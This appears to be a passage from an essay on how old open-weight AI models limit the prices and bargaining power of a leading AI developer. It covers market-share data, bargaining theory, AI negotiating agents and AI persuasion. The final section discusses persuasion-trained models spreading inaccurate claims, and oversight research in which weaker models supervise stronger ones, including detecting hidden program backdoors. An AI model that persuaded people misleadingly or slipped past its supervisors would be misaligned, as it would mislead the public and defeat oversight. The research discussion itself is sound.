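Improving the old copy helps the customer however far ahead the leader is. If further training raises the copy's value from 70 to 80, the leader's highest price falls by 10, whether the leader's own model is worth 100 or 300. Cheaper chips help less, since even free chips would save the customer only 5. On a task with a ceiling, the leader can never charge much. If a perfect translation is worth 100 and the old copy's is worth 98, the leader can charge at most 7, which is the 2 in extra quality plus the 5 the customer saves on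 chips.

The protected amount can shrink even if the old model still works just as well. A law firm that drafts contracts with an old model may have to cut its fees once its competitors use the leader's model. If the old model's value to the firm drops from 70 to 20, the firm is left with 15.

The same arithmetic applies if a consolidator wants something other than money, such as access to a ministry's records. At first the ministry would refuse any condition that was worse for it than paying 35, but later it might accept one as bad as paying 235. The consolidator could also charge nothing for several years, until its customers had got rid of the staff and machines they needed to run anything else.

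### Why so many buyers pay for the best

The price limit works only if customers would switch. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that many didn't, even when switching looked like an obvious gain. On the routing service OpenRouter, closed models handled an average of 80 per cent of the text and earned more than 95 per cent of the revenue, at about six times the price of open models. Some customers chose a closed model over an open one that was cheaper and scored higher.

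Nagle and Yue estimate that if all these customers had switched, users across the whole market would have saved 24.8 billion dollars in 2025. They estimate that people who had already chosen open models were saving 1.23 billion at most. The larger figure is rough because OpenRouter handled less than 1 per cent of the market, and other ways of scaling up its data give figures from 20 to 48 billion.

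The estimate also relies on benchmark scores being accurate measures of usefulness. Open models tend to do better on public tests than on private ones, so some customers may have been right to think that the closed model suited their work better. Nagle and Yue suggest other possible reasons for choosing closed models, including the cost of switching, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models, but they couldn't separate these in the data.

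Buyers have since become much more willing to use open models. The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway that routes developers' requests to many models. The table's figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) for June, Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* for July, and Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) for August. The last column is calculated from the other two.

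| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of text | Open models' share of spending | Price of closed models relative to open ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | under 4% | at least 9.8 times |
| July | 36% | almost 9% | about 6 times |
| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 times |

In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) put open models' share of text above 70 per cent. The investor Tomasz Tunguz gives a similar figure, 69.1 per cent, for OpenRouter, where closed models had dominated in Nagle and Yue's data. The change is too large to be only noise, although Vercel and OpenRouter both attract developers who can switch easily, and Lambert's *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026) calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

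Some buyers switch models quickly. DeepSeek's models handled under 1 per cent of the text on Vercel's gateway in April, and by July only Anthropic's handled more. DeepSeek gained most in consumer products such as personal assistants, where Google's share fell by more than half in a month.

Most of the money still goes to closed models. Anthropic handled 32 per cent of the gateway's text in June and received 61 per cent of the spending, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. Its customers paid at least 13 times as much as users of open models for the same amount of text.

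Paying more for a closed model can be sensible when a person has to check the work. Suppose a programming task costs 1 dollar with an open model and 7.80 dollars with a closed one, and a programmer paid 100 dollars an hour checks the result. The closed model is the better buy if it saves the programmer a little over four minutes.

Closed models are also further ahead in some kinds of work than their overall scores suggest. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 rating points on a test of professional work, enough to win about 63 per cent of direct comparisons. On a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41 per cent. Closed services usually come with the security certificates and privacy terms that large companies need, while users of open models often have to arrange these themselves.

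In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert writes that businesses he has talked to still find the best closed models better at most things. But these businesses are under great pressure to move repetitive tasks to small open models, which can be ten times faster and a hundred times cheaper. Buyers therefore seem to use open models for tasks those models do well enough, and to pay the leading developers for the rest. An old open model would probably limit prices for the simpler tasks for years, but it would soon stop limiting them for the more demanding ones.

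### Whether open models hold closed prices down

Open models could hold prices down even if hardly anybody used them. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that "they don't need to win market share to set the price". In the example, a leader that charged slightly less than 35 would keep every customer, and the old copy would have no users even though it was the only reason the price wasn't 100. Low spending on open models is therefore weak evidence that they don't matter.

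There is little direct evidence that open models lower the prices of closed ones. The premium for closed models on Vercel's gateway fell and then rose as open models spread, and it depends partly on which models people used. The leading closed-model companies also compete with one another, which would keep prices down even without open models. A single leader far ahead of the others would not face that competition.

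*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites research by Demirer and colleagues showing that open models' share of one marketplace changes with their price and ability relative to closed models. So at least some buyers treat the two as substitutes, which is necessary for open models to limit the price of closed ones. The finding doesn't show how much more closed models would cost without open ones.

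Björkegren looked for signs that investors expect open and closed models to have different effects. He compared US government bond yields, the annual returns buyers receive, before and after the release of 23 open and 24 closed models between late 2022 and 2025. In the 15 trading days on either side of a release, long-term yields typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed models and rose by about as much around open ones. The reaction didn't depend noticeably on how far a model was behind the frontier.

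Investors might believe that open models spread the gains from AI more widely, or that companies will borrow more to build systems around them. But Björkegren warns that release dates could coincide with other events that move bond prices, and he has few releases to study. Share prices would be a more direct sign of lost profits. He found hints that American technology companies closely associated with AI did worse around open releases, but the results were too noisy for him to be sure.

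All of this evidence concerns open models that were new or nearly new. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of six weeks, and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old. A model that lost half its traffic every six weeks would keep about 0.25 per cent of it after a year. This doesn't prove that old models become useless, since buyers may leave them just because better ones are available. But because buyers switch so quickly, nobody has yet observed a market in which the only open alternative was three years old.

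Even if that happened, the old model's own price would be hard to raise. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised the price of its models' output by 2.3 to 4.6 times in August. Other companies can host the same weights, so customers can look for a cheaper host or run the model themselves.

### Bargaining when one side can walk away

Small customers must accept the leader's price or go without, but a government or a large firm can negotiate. Suppose a deal between a state and the leader would be worth 100 in total, and the two would split it equally if neither had an alternative. Economists disagree about how much an old model worth 30 would help the state.

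*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared two answers. One, the outside-option principle, implies that the old model would make no difference. The state would get 50 from the deal and only 30 by walking away and using the old model, so the leader can ignore its threat to leave. If the old model were worth 60, the leader would have to offer the state 60, but no more.

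The Nash bargaining solution gives each side what it would have without an agreement, then divides the rest equally. With a fallback of 30, the state gets 30 plus half of the remaining 70, or 65.

| Value of the old model to the state | State's share under the outside-option principle | State's share under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 65 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 90 | 90 | 95 |

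In the experiment, people bargained over a sum of money that shrank with delay, and one side could leave and take a fixed payment. The outside-option principle predicted the results better than the Nash solution did.

This rule applies only when a party has to end the talks to get its alternative, as the people in the experiment did. The Nash solution fits better when a party benefits from its alternative while the talks continue, because a deadlock then hurts it less.

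Both situations could arise with AI. A tax office that already runs an old model alongside the leader's service could keep collecting taxes through months of deadlock, so the Nash solution fits. A firm that has the files but no machines to run them on would have to give up on the deal and rebuild its systems before it got anything from the old model. The outside-option principle fits this firm better, and a model worth 30 would give it no bargaining power. An old model is therefore worth much more in a negotiation if it is already in use.

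The difference grows as the leader improves. If a deal becomes worth 300, each side would get 150 if neither had an alternative. Under the outside-option principle, an old model worth 60, which used to improve the state's terms, no longer does. Under the Nash solution, it still adds 30, half its value, however large the deal becomes. The outside-option principle therefore implies that an old model helps only if its value exceeds a threshold, which rises with the leader's capability.

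### If the leader cuts off access

A leader can pressure the state by cutting off service during the talks. The outcome then depends on how well each side fares during the dispute. If a deal is worth S, and the dispute leaves the state with d and the leader with e, the Nash bargaining solution gives the state (S + d − e) / 2.

Suppose a cut-off would stop pensions and hospital systems, leaving the state 40 worse off and the leader with nothing. The state's share of a deal worth 100 would then be only 30. If an old model could keep the services running and prevent that loss, the state's share would rise to 50. If the model also provided benefits worth 30, the share would rise to 65. An old model's greatest value in bargaining is that it removes a threat as well as providing an alternative.

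But the leader has a fallback too. If it could sell the unused computing power to other customers for 50, the state's share would fall from 65 to 40. A leader with thousands of customers loses little by cutting one off. Customers would have more bargaining power if they negotiated together, since the leader would find it harder to replace them all at once.

A government that needs six months to buy chips and adapt its software will suffer the full loss during that time, and may give in before the old model is ready. Using the old model for a small part of the work from the start would cost something, but it would keep the machines running and the staff in practice.

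An old model would give a state no bargaining power against a leader that doesn't want a deal. If the leader would gain more from the state's collapse than from the state's business, no reasonable offer would persuade it to restore the service. The state could still use the old model to pay the pensions.

### When a weaker agent does the bargaining

Companies have started to let AI agents negotiate for them. Walmart, for example, uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. People who relied on an old model for this would have a weaker negotiator than counterparts who used a newer one.

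In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated such negotiations over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost. The researchers used negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek's R1 as a baseline, then replaced one side with a weaker model.

Weak buyers paid up to about 2 per cent more than R1 did, while weak sellers received 9.5 per cent less on average. The worst seller was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which received 14 per cent less. It was about two years older than R1, making it the closest thing in the experiment to a stale model. Zhu and colleagues describe these losses as lost profit, but their figures are for the price paid, so the fall in profit would be larger. If an item cost the seller 80 and would normally sell for 100, a price 9.5 per cent lower would cut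 the profit almost in half.

Some of the mistakes were basic. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went over its user's budget in almost 12 per cent of cases, compared with under 2 per cent for R1. Several weaker buyer models told the seller their budget and then accepted an offer above the retail price. The experiment had no human customers, so it couldn't show whether people would notice these mistakes.

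Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings, with a budget of 100 dollars each. The agents negotiated in four parallel markets. In two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In the other two, everyone had Opus, and the employees later exchanged the real goods according to the deals made in one of these.

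For the same item, Opus got 2.68 dollars more than Haiku as a seller and paid 2.45 dollars less as a buyer. These differences were 12 or 13 per cent of the average price, which was about 20 dollars. Opus sold a broken bicycle for 65 dollars, while Haiku sold the same one to the same buyer for 38. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each.

The people represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair, and deals made by Opus got 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. If they had all chosen by tossing a coin, 17 or more would have picked Opus about one time in six.

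Employees trading unwanted belongings with colleagues may not check very carefully whether they got a bad deal. A procurement department would compare prices more carefully, but even it might struggle to spot a bad deal if every supplier used the leader's agent and it had no better result to compare with. Opus and Haiku also came from the same generation, so the experiment measured the effect of using a smaller model, not an older one.

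Instructing an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference in Project Deal, but patience mattered a great deal in a later experiment. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They told each agent how much a delay would reduce the value of a deal. These settings accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the agents divided the gains. This is encouraging for holders of an old model, because they can tell their agent to be patient, and they can actually wait for a better deal if the old model keeps their services running in the meantime.

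Liang and Xu found that the stronger model didn't always get a larger share of the gains. Among OpenAI's models it did, but only slightly, with a buyer's share falling from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent when it switched from GPT-5.2 to the weaker GPT-5-mini. Between companies, a model's developer predicted the result better than its capability did. Alibaba's best Qwen model was a capable negotiator by other measures, but it kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to other companies' models.

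More seriously, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for medium-strength models and zero for the best. There seems to be a real threshold, above which extra capability has almost none of these mistakes left to prevent. Even users of a very weak model could protect themselves with a simple program that checks each contract for a loss before anyone signs it.

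In most cases, a weaker negotiator lost less than 15 per cent of the price or a few points of the gains. A state could tolerate such losses for a long time. But the agents were bargaining over ordinary goods and supply contracts. A consolidator could bargain over things that have no market price, such as access to government records, and could threaten to cut off its service if its offers were refused.

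### Resisting persuasion

An alternative strengthens its owner's bargaining position only if the owner believes it works. A consolidator could therefore gain by persuading officials that their old model was dangerous or useless. Buterin's answer was to give people AI that checks the messages they receive. If that AI were an old model, it would have to help them resist persuasion by a stronger one.

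For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and several universities had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 models, and measured how far their opinions moved. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Size mattered less, as a model trained with ten times as much compute moved opinions about 1.6 percentage points further. Once trained to persuade, a small open model from Meta was about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

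An old model may therefore be closer to the leader's model in political persuasion than in long cyber attacks. That would help a group answer the leader's campaign with its own. It would help less with defending against the leader's campaign, because a model that can write a persuasive reply may still miss what is misleading in the original message. The leader could also train its newest model to persuade, and might discover methods that the experiment didn't include.

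Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. A defensive model that can search reliable sources can catch inaccuracies such as invented statistics, even if it is less capable than the model that produced them. But it would not catch a persuader that said only true things and left out facts that weakened its case.

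Some evidence suggests that an old model can weaken false beliefs people already hold. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo talked to people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Current open models are far more capable than GPT-4 Turbo, so they could presumably do the same. However, no rival AI was arguing for the conspiracy theory in the study.

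In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two strong models argue for different answers to questions about a text that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. This suggests that people can follow an argument beyond their own knowledge if both sides have a good advocate, but people relying on an old model would have the weaker one.

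*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, estimated how often weaker models could successfully supervise stronger ones in four games. With a gap of 400 rating points, the estimate was 52 per cent for debate and 9 to 14 per cent for the other three, which included finding a hidden backdoor in a program. In an ordinary contest, a side that far behind would have an expected score of about 9 per cent, so having the truth on its side seems to help a weaker debater a lot. But the estimates allow for a chain of intermediate models, each supervising a slightly stronger one, which holders of a single frozen copy wouldn't have. The games also used AI players, not people under pressure.

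Nobody appears to have tested Buterin's proposal directly, by having a strong model try to persuade people while an older model advises them. An experiment would need true messages as well as misleading ones, because an adviser that told people to distrust everything would make them hard to fool but would also lead them to reject true messages. It should use advisers of several ages to find out whether their usefulness declines gradually or disappears below some level of capability. It should also run for weeks, since a consolidator could build trust before asking for anything, and let the persuader practise against the adviser first, as a leader could.
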